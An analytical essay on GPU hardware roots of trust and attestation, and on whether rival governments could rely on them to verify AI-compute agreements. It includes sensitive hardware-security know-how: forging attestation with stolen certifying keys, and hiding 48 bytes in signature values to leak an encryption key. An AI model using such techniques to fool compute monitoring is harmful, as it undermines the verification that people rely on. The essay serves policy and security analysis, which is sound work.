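# Whether rival governments can share a hardware root of trust

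## What a hardware root of trust is and who controls it

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip on which all other claims about the chip's security depend. It includes keys and the first code the chip runs, which cannot be changed. When the machine starts, the root of trust ensures that only approved software takes control. It later lets the chip prove to a remote party which software that was. No deeper part of the chip can check the root of trust, so anyone who relies on these proofs has to trust it on faith or on evidence from outside the chip.

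The technology was first developed for commercial use. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company would like proof that the company's staff cannot read the patient records on them, and chipmakers sell features for this purpose under the name "confidential computing". More recently, researchers have proposed using the technology to check agreements between rival states to limit or inspect each other's work on artificial intelligence. The chips that do the work could supply part of the evidence, as signed reports of what they are running. In such an agreement, the Prover is the state or firm whose computing is under inspection, and the Verifier is the party that inspects it. The Verifier can trust the reports only as far as it trusts the part of the chip that signs them. NVIDIA, the American company that leads the design of AI hardware, controls nearly everything about that part in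 its data-centre chips.

### Inside the root of trust

The contents of a root of trust are easiest to see in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the first instructions are in read-only memory, which nobody can update after the chip is made, so the designers keep this code as simple as they can. Its main task is to check the digital signature on the next piece of software and run that software only if the signature is good. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The next piece then checks the one after it, and so on up to the ordinary software. This process is called secure boot. If a check fails, an OpenTitan device does not start.

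The first code to run checks signatures against public keys, which OpenTitan holds in memory that the factory can write only once. The factory also gives each device its own secret root key, which software cannot read. The chip derives further keys from it that it can use to identify itself and sign statements.

NVIDIA publishes much less about its own design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together how the H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, does the same things. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used to train most AI models.) They report that each H100 leaves manufacture with a unique device identity key in its fuses, and only one small security processor on the chip can read the key. The key comes with a certificate, a signed statement by NVIDIA that the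 key belongs to a genuine GPU. At start-up, a chain of small processors checks and launches firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. In some machines, a separate controller made by Microchip adds a check at the front of the chain. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

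*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap that secure boot leaves. Firmware can carry a valid signature and still contain a recently discovered flaw, or belong to a version that the vendor has withdrawn. Whoever runs the host computer can also change the GPU's security settings. A distant party therefore needs to know which signed firmware is running and how the operator has configured the GPU. Attestation provides this information in a report, signed by the chip, of which firmware and software it is running.

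### One attestation from start to finish

The procedure below is for a single H100. It also applies to the later Blackwell generation, since NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* calls the process identical and refers readers to the Hopper instructions. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the confidential mode is also available on the H800 and H20. NVIDIA built those models for the Chinese market under American export rules, so both the United States and China already have chips with this root of trust.

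1. The Verifier chooses a random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the GPU with a request for a report. The report must contain the same number. The Prover therefore cannot answer with a recording from some earlier day when the chip was running approved firmware.

2. The GPU gathers its measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a group of settings, and it changes if anyone alters what lies behind it. An H100 report has 64 records of this kind. They cover the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up, the microcode that the driver loads, and some settings that can change while the chip runs.

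3. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key. It derives this key by mixing the secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware, which ties the key both to the individual chip and to the code on it. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

4. The Verifier checks who vouches for the signature. It follows a chain of five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device, one for the NVIDIA office that provisions devices, one for the GPU model, and a root certificate that NVIDIA signs for itself. The Verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because a doctored driver on the Prover's machine could hand over a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

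5. The Verifier compares the measurements with reference values. These are lists of correct hashes for each version of the driver and firmware, in files that NVIDIA signs and hosts. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

In practice, the verification software that Gu and colleagues studied checks the certificates before it requests the report, but this order doesn't affect the logic. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists many separate results, including whether the nonce matches, whether each certificate is valid and unrevoked, whether the report's signature is valid, and whether the measurements match the reference values. It also lists whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled.

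A pass shows the Verifier that a genuine NVIDIA GPU was running firmware that NVIDIA recognises, in approved settings, when it produced the report. The report does not show which model the chip went on to train, or for how long. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a Verifier that wants continuing assurance would have to repeat it. The result also depends on a trust anchor, meaning whatever a party accepts without further proof when it checks a claim. Here the anchor is the root of trust in the silicon together with the root key that certifies it.

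### Six points of control

Each step of the procedure depends on something someone else did earlier. Sorting these dependencies by who could corrupt them gives six points of control.

| Point of control | What its holder decides | Holder for an H100 today |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuits and the first code | NVIDIA |
| Manufacture | Whether the silicon matches the design | TSMC, in Taiwan |
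| Creation of keys | Which devices count as genuine | NVIDIA |
| Ownership | Where the chip sits and who can touch it | The buyer |
| Firmware signing | Which firmware the chip will run | NVIDIA |
| Reference values and revocations | Which genuine chips pass a check | NVIDIA |

Whoever controls the design also controls how much others can find out about it. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two processors on the H100 produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA engineers named one in a talk and the company's patents name the other. They argue, reasonably, that this does not matter for a cloud customer, who has to trust both processors anyway. They also scanned the control registers that a host computer can reach, using about four million reads, and found that 1,042 still returned non-zero values in confidential mode. No public document explains what those registers do. The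 researchers asked NVIDIA for an explanation, and a government relying on the chip for a treaty would presumably want one too.

The identity key is written into a chip's fuses during production, but making chips and creating keys are still separate powers. A factory could alter circuits without ever learning a key. Someone who copied a fused key could imitate that one chip from then on. A forger would gain far more from the signing keys higher up the certificate chain. With the key that certifies new devices, a forger could issue a valid certificate to an ordinary laptop, program it to send the expected hashes, and pass every step above with no GPU present.

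Ownership is the only point of control the Prover would normally hold, and owning NVIDIA's hardware does not come with any keys. The buyer decides where the chip goes and what programs it runs, but cannot replace NVIDIA's root key with its own. NVIDIA comes closest to saying this in the manuals for its networking equipment, where it states that attestation certificates from anyone else "are not supported". OpenTitan's design, by contrast, lets the buyer install keys for all but the earliest boot stages.

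The owner does have physical possession of the chip, and the commercial security model largely leaves out hostile owners with a laboratory. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that the GPU should resist. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe its internal connections, and consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. It may be fair to assume that a cloud company with customers to lose won't attempt them, but a state that wanted to cheat on an agreement could spend years on the problem and destroy many chips in the process.

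The last row of the table covers three web services that NVIDIA runs. One performs the whole check for a customer, one supplies reference values, and one provides revocation status. A Verifier can run the comparison on its own computers using tools NVIDIA has published, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* instructs users who fetch the reference-value files by hand to supply a key from an NVIDIA developer account. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of the GPU under test, which gives the company some record of who is checking which GPU.

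A customer who uses another firm's attestation service may still depend on the chip's maker. Intel sells its own attestation service, but it forwards evidence from NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA's service and passes back the answer. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns an error.

Internet standards distinguish the party that vouches for a device's keys (the Endorser) from the party that publishes the correct measurements (the Reference Value Provider). The technology does not require them to be the same organisation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* names the company as both for its networking products.

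### What states would want the reports for

Governments could use such reports to show each other that they are following the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation in which each party races ahead because it suspects that its competitors are breaking the rules and fears falling behind if it complies. Evidence that the others are complying would weaken that motive. Chips are an attractive source of this evidence because a report can in principle reveal one fact, such as how much computation a training run used, without exposing the model or the data.

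A rule might forbid either state to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without notifying the other. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above the same threshold, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10^25 operations. Both regimes relied on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical means of checking such figures.

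Attestation alone would not check it either. The Verifier would also need a trustworthy count of operations from each chip and a way to know which chips had worked together, since the largest developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s at once. Attestation would then show that the counting firmware was the version both sides had approved. The counting is less mature than the attestation. The H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. No one has a working prototype of a purpose-built meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have them. Some proposals, known as FlexHEG, put the meter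 in a separate sealed processor beside the AI chip.

A meter of this kind only reports. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from those that enforce a rule, and the same function can often take either form. A chip might report its location or refuse to work in a forbidden country. It might count operations, or require a licence and stop when it expires. A Prover under a reporting scheme can still break the agreement and face the consequences. Under a licensing scheme, whoever issues the licences can halt the Prover's computing by declining to renew them, even if the Prover has broken no rule.

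Today's GPUs already refuse firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, and in confidential mode they run programs only after attestation succeeds. But the customer decides whether to switch the GPU to its ready state after the checks pass, so the attestation requirement protects the customer. An agreement with enforcement would have to take that decision away from the Prover.

NVIDIA introduced a repair for some Hopper GPUs that permanently disables faulty memory channels by setting fuses, which altered the chips' measurements. NVIDIA warned customers that older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate, so sound GPUs could fail attestation. Under a reporting agreement, such a fault would produce a false alarm for the two governments to sort out. If the chips had to pass attestation to run, it would shut down machines whose owner had done nothing wrong.

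## The argument that one state's trust anchor cannot satisfy its rivals

NVIDIA, an American company subject to American law, holds four of the six points of control over an H100's root of trust. A Chinese official who had to rely on the chip's reports would probably object that the United States could arrange for false ones. An American official would object in the same way to an AI chip from Huawei, a Chinese company.

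1. The maker of a chip can plant a flaw in its root of trust.
2. The maker's government can compel or persuade it to do so.
3. The flaw may escape the rival's inspection.
4. In a contest over advanced AI, the stakes would make the flaw worth using.
5. Therefore a rival state cannot rely on the anchor.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who favour verification, count untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" of using features built into AI chips, and add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may have to replace insecure chips altogether. But the conclusion that one state's trust anchor cannot satisfy its rivals treats reliance as a single thing, whereas a state can rely on a chip in several ways, each with its own danger.

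### Who has to fear what

A rival's anchor may report falsely, leak secrets or switch the hardware off. A false clean report harms the Verifier by hiding a violation, while a false alarm harms a Prover that has kept the rules. Leaks harm the Prover because its secrets pass through the chip. These might include the weights of a model (the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to copy it) or the location of a military data centre. A shutdown also harms the Prover, which loses the use of its machines.

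Which dangers are serious depends on whose firms made the chip.

| Chips from | Data centre in | What the Prover fears from the maker | What the Verifier fears from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | China | False alarms, leaks, shutdown | Little |
| Chinese firms | China | Little | False clean reports |
| American firms | United States | Little | False clean reports |
| Chinese firms | United States | False alarms, leaks, shutdown | Little |

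The table covers only what the maker might do. An American Verifier checking American chips in China would still have to worry that the chips' Chinese owner had tampered with them.

In an agreement between equals, each state would be both Prover and Verifier. If both used American chips, China would have to worry about leaks, shutdown and false accusations as a Prover, and about false clean reports from American data centres as a Verifier. The United States would have little to fear from the chipmaker in either role. If each state used its own firms' chips, the makers would pose little threat of leaks or shutdown, but each state would have to worry about whether the other's chips reported accurately. If China switched to domestic chips, it would therefore have less to fear as a Prover, but the United States would have more to fear as a Verifier.

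### Can a maker plant a flaw, and would anyone find it?

Nobody seriously disputes that a maker could plant a flaw. Someone with NVIDIA's signing keys would not need to change the silicon, since they could certify a fake device, approve doctored firmware or revoke a genuine GPU's certificate.

Detection is harder to judge, as the best-known case, Dual_EC_DRBG, shows. NIST, the American standards agency, approved this method of generating random numbers in 2006. Computers make cryptographic keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reproduce the keys. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible.

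At each step, the generator multiplies both points, P and Q, by a secret number, s. It takes its next secret number from sP and its visible output from sQ. Suppose whoever chose the points picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person could recover sQ from one visible output by trying the 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator drops. They could then compute d × sQ = sP, which gives them the generator's next secret number and lets them predict everything it produces afterwards.

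Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could not say whether anyone had d, because elliptic curves make it infeasible to compute d from P and Q. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, still describe the NSA's intent as a matter of speculation. The standard was public and experts quickly spotted the possible trapdoor, but they could not show from the mathematics alone that anyone had d.

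Suspicion can also be wrong. Aarne and Petrie mention DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, as another design that people suspected the NSA of weakening. For years critics wondered whether some unexplained tables in DES hid a backdoor. In 1994 one of its IBM designers explained that the tables protected against an attack that outside researchers had not known about when DES was designed. However, the NSA had also backed a key so short that computers could eventually try every possibility.

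Aarne and Petrie think that planted weaknesses might be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences, because that field is less developed than cryptography. Inspectors have methods for finding hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip's circuits. But the argument requires only that a flaw may get past them, and present evidence supports that.

### Governments and the firms they can reach

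The clearest case of a government using a supplier against the supplier's own customers is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported from a classified CIA history that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. They rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages, and did not need to compel the company because they owned it. The Germans left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018.

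Many governments kept buying from Crypto AG even after Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they distrusted its links to the West. The main rivals of the United States had thus acted on the argument decades before anyone could prove that it applied to Crypto AG.

There is less evidence about compulsion. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and American officials often cite it against Huawei. In the United States, the FBI obtained a court order in February 2016 telling Apple to write and sign a version of its phone software that would remove the limits on guessing one iPhone's passcode. Apple refused. The government dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled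 whether it could force a company to sign such software. Apple's resistance might somewhat reassure a foreign government, but that government couldn't know about a secret demand.

A government may also be able to tamper with hardware without the maker's help. An NSA document from 2010, which journalists published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment bound for foreign customers and fitting the equipment with implants. A rival therefore has reason to consider how a chip reaches its buyer as well as the loyalty of the company that designed it.

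Whether a planted flaw would be worth using depends on what it does. A remote shutdown is conspicuous and would probably work only once, so a government would have reason to save it for a war or a severe crisis. A flaw that leaks information or falsely reports that a device is clean can operate unnoticed for years. The Crypto AG case suggests that governments will keep a quiet operation going for decades if it produces enough intelligence.

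Proof of a backdoor could lose NVIDIA foreign customers, which gives the company a good reason to resist adding one. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But this commercial incentive is weaker protection against a government that thinks it could gain a decisive lead in AI by continuing work that its rival has agreed to stop.

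### American chips in Chinese data centres

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked the company for supporting documents. In its statement, the regulator did not identify a particular flaw in the H20. It complained about tracking and shutdown, which are the Prover's fears, and did not raise the accuracy of the chip's attestation reports.

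The next day NVIDIA denied that its products had backdoors for remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). NVIDIA's longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip for which the American government held spare keys and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

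These are plausible reasons for NVIDIA not to build such a thing, but they don't prove that it hasn't, and outsiders can't check because the company publishes too little about its firmware. The statement also allows for monitoring software that customers knowingly install and control, which NVIDIA has since released.

In December 2025, TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that checks where its chips are. The software uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measures how long messages take to travel between the GPU and servers that NVIDIA runs. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only if someone has copied the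 chip's key to a device nearer the server. The location check therefore depends on the root of trust to protect that key.

NVIDIA (2026) announced the general release of the product, Fleet Intelligence, in May. A program on each of the customer's servers sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. The company has published the program's source code so that customers can audit it. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a GPU or change how it behaves. That addresses the fear that this software could shut down GPUs, but not the objection to tracking.

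The software was optional at first. By early November 2026, NVIDIA was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that NVIDIA did not then automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November, the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* explains that NVIDIA will use the system to verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it offers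 cryptographic attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out Hopper chips such as the H20.

NVIDIA made this announcement just before its executives appeared at a series of congressional hearings. The episode supports the premise that a government can persuade a chipmaker, since sixteen months after the H20 summons, NVIDIA was making some foreign customers install monitoring software for the benefit of American inspectors. It is not evidence of a secret backdoor, because the company announced the policy and published the code.

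Congress may soon make security mechanisms mandatory for some exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment, so that it could reliably verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The department could choose a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, and periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would count as physical. The bill would therefore not necessarily put anything new inside a chip.

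The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it.

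Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither measure was yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act contains no general power to plant backdoors, but it would show Chinese officials that Washington can order an American chipmaker to serve American security aims in products it sells abroad.

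### The reverse case

The United States has mostly kept Chinese firms out of a comparable position. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee urged American companies to avoid Huawei equipment. A defence act in 2018 barred federal agencies from buying it, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale. The government's public case rested largely on the company's ties to the Chinese state and the state's power to give it orders, much as Beijing's case against the H20 rested on what American lawmakers wanted. The government did not publish technical proof that Huawei had planted a backdoor.

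From 2010, Britain inspected Huawei's equipment and source code at a centre in Oxfordshire that Huawei funded and British intelligence oversaw. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could offer only limited assurance. The inspectors had found serious defects, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. After years of privileged access, the inspectors had no proof of a planted flaw but could not confidently rule one out. In 2020, after new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, Britain ordered telecoms companies to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

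In written questions after a June 2025 hearing, a US lawmaker asked NVIDIA's witness about data-centre components from companies with ties to adversarial governments, and whether someone might build backdoors into them during manufacture (U.S. Congress, 2025). This concern would apply even if every AI chip in the data centre were American.

China has built its own anchor before. The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a small security chip that records a computer's start-up software and can attest to it. An industry consortium in which American companies were prominent wrote the standard. In 2007 China's cryptography regulator published the specification for an alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which performs similar functions with Chinese cryptographic algorithms. Version 2.0 of the TPM standard later allowed those algorithms, so rivals could follow one specification while each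 used chips and cryptography from suppliers it trusted. This let a country protect its own computers, but it gave neither China nor the United States a reason to believe a report from the other's chips.

If the United States had to verify work on Huawei's AI chips in China, it would be in that position on a much larger scale. The chips could hardly spy on America from a Chinese data centre, and it would not matter to the United States if they stopped. All of the danger would lie in false clean reports. (Some Chinese processors derive from American designs, so the line between one side's chips and the other's is not always sharp.)

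### What China's purchases of the H200 show

The most practical reply to the argument is that states buy their rivals' hardware when they need it enough. In December 2025, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review in January, and Financial Express reports that its conditions included third-party testing in the United States. The chips come from Taiwan, so sending them through the United States also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

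According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the Chinese government was reportedly concerned that Nvidia's H200 chips had hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through American territory.

China's customs officers stopped the first shipments of NVIDIA's H200 chips in January 2026. Officials told Chinese companies to buy the chips only when strictly necessary and gave no reason, according to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer*, which cites the *Financial Times*. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but NVIDIA had not yet delivered any chips to them. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

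Beijing then eased its position slightly. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had received their first deliveries. The United States had licensed each to buy what James understood to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

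NVIDIA sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, a category that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were then held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months.

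Demand also exists outside official channels. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents found projects worth $3.2 billion that involved restricted NVIDIA processors. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) says the projects involved ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities, although the total includes both planned and completed purchases. Buyers linked to the Chinese state were evidently willing to use American chips despite the regulator's warnings.

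Beijing's reluctance is also an imperfect measure of its distrust. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) attributes the slow approvals partly to a wish to promote domestic chips. A government with that aim would have reason to emphasize the danger of backdoors even if it thought the danger small. A company's decision to buy, meanwhile, shows that the company values the chips, but it may care less about espionage than the state does. The H200 record therefore refutes the claim that China will never use American hardware, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the Chinese government trusts that hardware.

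### Degrees of trust

The Chinese government seems to adjust its caution to how a chip will be used. In August 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20, but Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest against any government or national security work. This is sensible if a flaw is possible but unproven, because a leak from a military laboratory would do more harm than one from a shopping app's recommendation system.

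Trust can also vary by component. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one bloc might design and make the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other bloc's FlexHEG devices, because the owner could keep the maker away from the finished devices and so prevent it from exploiting many kinds of backdoor. They reject the same arrangement for the security processor inside the enclosure, which they call the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing mechanism might let the maker restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

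A Verifier can still learn something from a report it only partly trusts. Suppose American analysts put the chance that China is breaking an agreement at 20 per cent. A compliant China would always produce a clean report, while a cheating China could produce one only if its chips had a planted flaw. If the analysts put the chance of such a flaw at 10 per cent, a clean report cuts their estimate of cheating from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If they put it at 50 per cent, the estimate falls to 11 per cent.

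This reasoning wrongly treats the chance of a flaw as independent of the chance of cheating. A state that intended to cheat would have the strongest motive to plant a flaw. The analysts therefore need to estimate how likely a flaw is if China is cheating. If the answer is 90 per cent, a clean report lowers their estimate of the chance that China is cheating only from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. Other evidence would help more, provided that the same flaw could not corrupt it. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Features on the chip are only one layer, and the others include outside sensors, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

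Defenders of existing chips can fairly point out that suspecting a flaw doesn't demonstrate one. The regulator did not publish a backdoor in the H20, and the suspicion about the tables in DES turned out to be mistaken. This is a good answer to someone who claims that NVIDIA's chips are compromised, but a government deciding whether to rest its security on them needs positive grounds for confidence. The argument should therefore conclude, more narrowly than it did at the start, that a rival can't safely rely on the anchor *alone* for a very important fact that it has no other way to check.

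### Buying a chip for work and accepting its testimony

A company that buys an H200 to train a model can check whether it works by running the same calculation on other hardware and comparing the answers. It can also keep sensitive projects off the machines and disconnect them from outside networks, which makes leaks and remote shutdown much harder. If the supplier becomes hostile, the buyer loses time and money but keeps the models it has already trained.

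A Verifier has few of these protections. It asks for a report because it cannot observe the computing directly, so it may have no independent way to check the report. A planted flaw could also affect every chip of the same design, and then reports from 100,000 chips would give no more assurance than a report from one.

Verification also weakens the Prover's best defence, since a chip that reports to a rival cannot be completely isolated. The Prover could read an attestation report before releasing it, but the report's digital signature contains numbers that look random. In a common type of signature with 384-bit keys, a malicious chip could hide up to 48 bytes of information in one of those numbers, and someone who knew the signing key could recover it. That is far too little space for a model's weights, but it would be enough for the 32-byte encryption key that protects them.

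China's purchases of the H200 are some evidence of what it would tolerate as the owner of American chips, but not of what it would accept as a Verifier, because no Chinese buyer had to believe an American chip's report about a data centre in the United States. An H200 with a hidden flaw can still train a useful model for ByteDance, but a report that falsely showed compliance at an American data centre could lead Beijing to keep observing limits that the United States had secretly abandoned.

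## Checking a chip's design and manufacture together

Two governments that distrust each other's chips could examine one together. They would need to check both that its published design is free of backdoors and that the finished chip matches that design. Neither check is enough alone, because a dishonest factory can alter a sound design, and a chip that matches its design will include any backdoor the design contains.

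Rival states have reason to suspect a chip's designer as well as its manufacturer, whereas research on hardware Trojans often assumes that a malicious factory has tampered with an honest designer's chip. Baker and colleagues consider the case in which the designer, the manufacturer, the data-centre operator and its customers all work together against the Verifier on their government's orders.

A chip design takes several forms before it reaches the factory. Engineers describe the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software turns this text into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which shows the shapes on each layer of the chip. The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the silicon. Someone could change the layout without changing the original text, so a joint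 audit has to check each form against the one before it.

### Searching the design for backdoors

The search is easiest if the design is already public. Two candidates are OpenTitan and Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022 for data-centre chips. Ansari reports that the main FlexHEG proposal recommends either of them for the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie prefer such projects to commercial designs because chip companies hurry to release products, plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and often tie their security features to other proprietary parts. Open projects tend to be short of money, but governments could fund them at little cost.

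Publishing the design of a root of trust doesn't reveal the rest of the chip. Companies license ready-made circuit blocks from one another, and a specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is "not a lot of transparency" about how secure those blocks are. Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier would also have to confirm that the open root of trust works as part of the chip, since a maker could include a perfect copy of OpenTitan but let another circuit decide which software runs.

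Experts can also read a public design and miss a fault. Formal verification replaces some of this reading with proof. Engineers state mathematically what a circuit must do, and software checks a proof that the circuit does so for every possible input, which ordinary testing could never cover. This suits rivals well because China and the United States could each check the same proof on their own computers with their own software, without having to trust the proof's author.

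Proofs have traditionally taken experts years, but AI is reducing the work involved. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a group of AI agents for five weeks to produce a small processor ready for manufacture. The proof-checking program Lean checked every proof, and Hickey reviewed none of them himself. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the same division of labour across the field, with language models helping to write proofs and conventional tools still guaranteeing that they are correct.

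Hickey's proofs covered only part of his chip. In the version he submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the rest in ordinary hardware code. He relied on other software to compare the later forms of the design, because no public tool could translate general hardware code into Lean. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods, and his processor is tiny compared with an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

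A proof of correctness shows only that a chip meets its specification, which may itself be flawed or incomplete. A chip could implement Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator with a suspected trapdoor, exactly as the standard required and pass the proof with the trapdoor intact. An encryption circuit proven to give the right answers could still reveal its key through its power consumption. Hickey leaves it to people to specify what the chip must do and what it must never do, and experts from both governments would have to agree on that specification.

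Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that the designers justify every choice to an international review. If the designers could not explain why they had picked one set of constants over the alternatives, the reviewers would suspect an ulterior motive. This would make it much harder to hide a weakness, but it would sometimes force a state to reveal what it knows about attacks. The designers of DES, for example, would have had to reveal such knowledge to explain their tables.

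A very suspicious state might reject any design that its rival had worked on before the talks began. The two sides could then design the part together from scratch, keeping only choices that neither objected to. Aarne and Petrie think this may be most necessary for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify mathematically. They expect existing designs to be adequate for the guarantee processor's logic, which reviewers can check afterwards. This division seems sensible, because joint design would be slow and governments could reserve it for the parts they have no good way to audit.

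### Comparing the chip with the design

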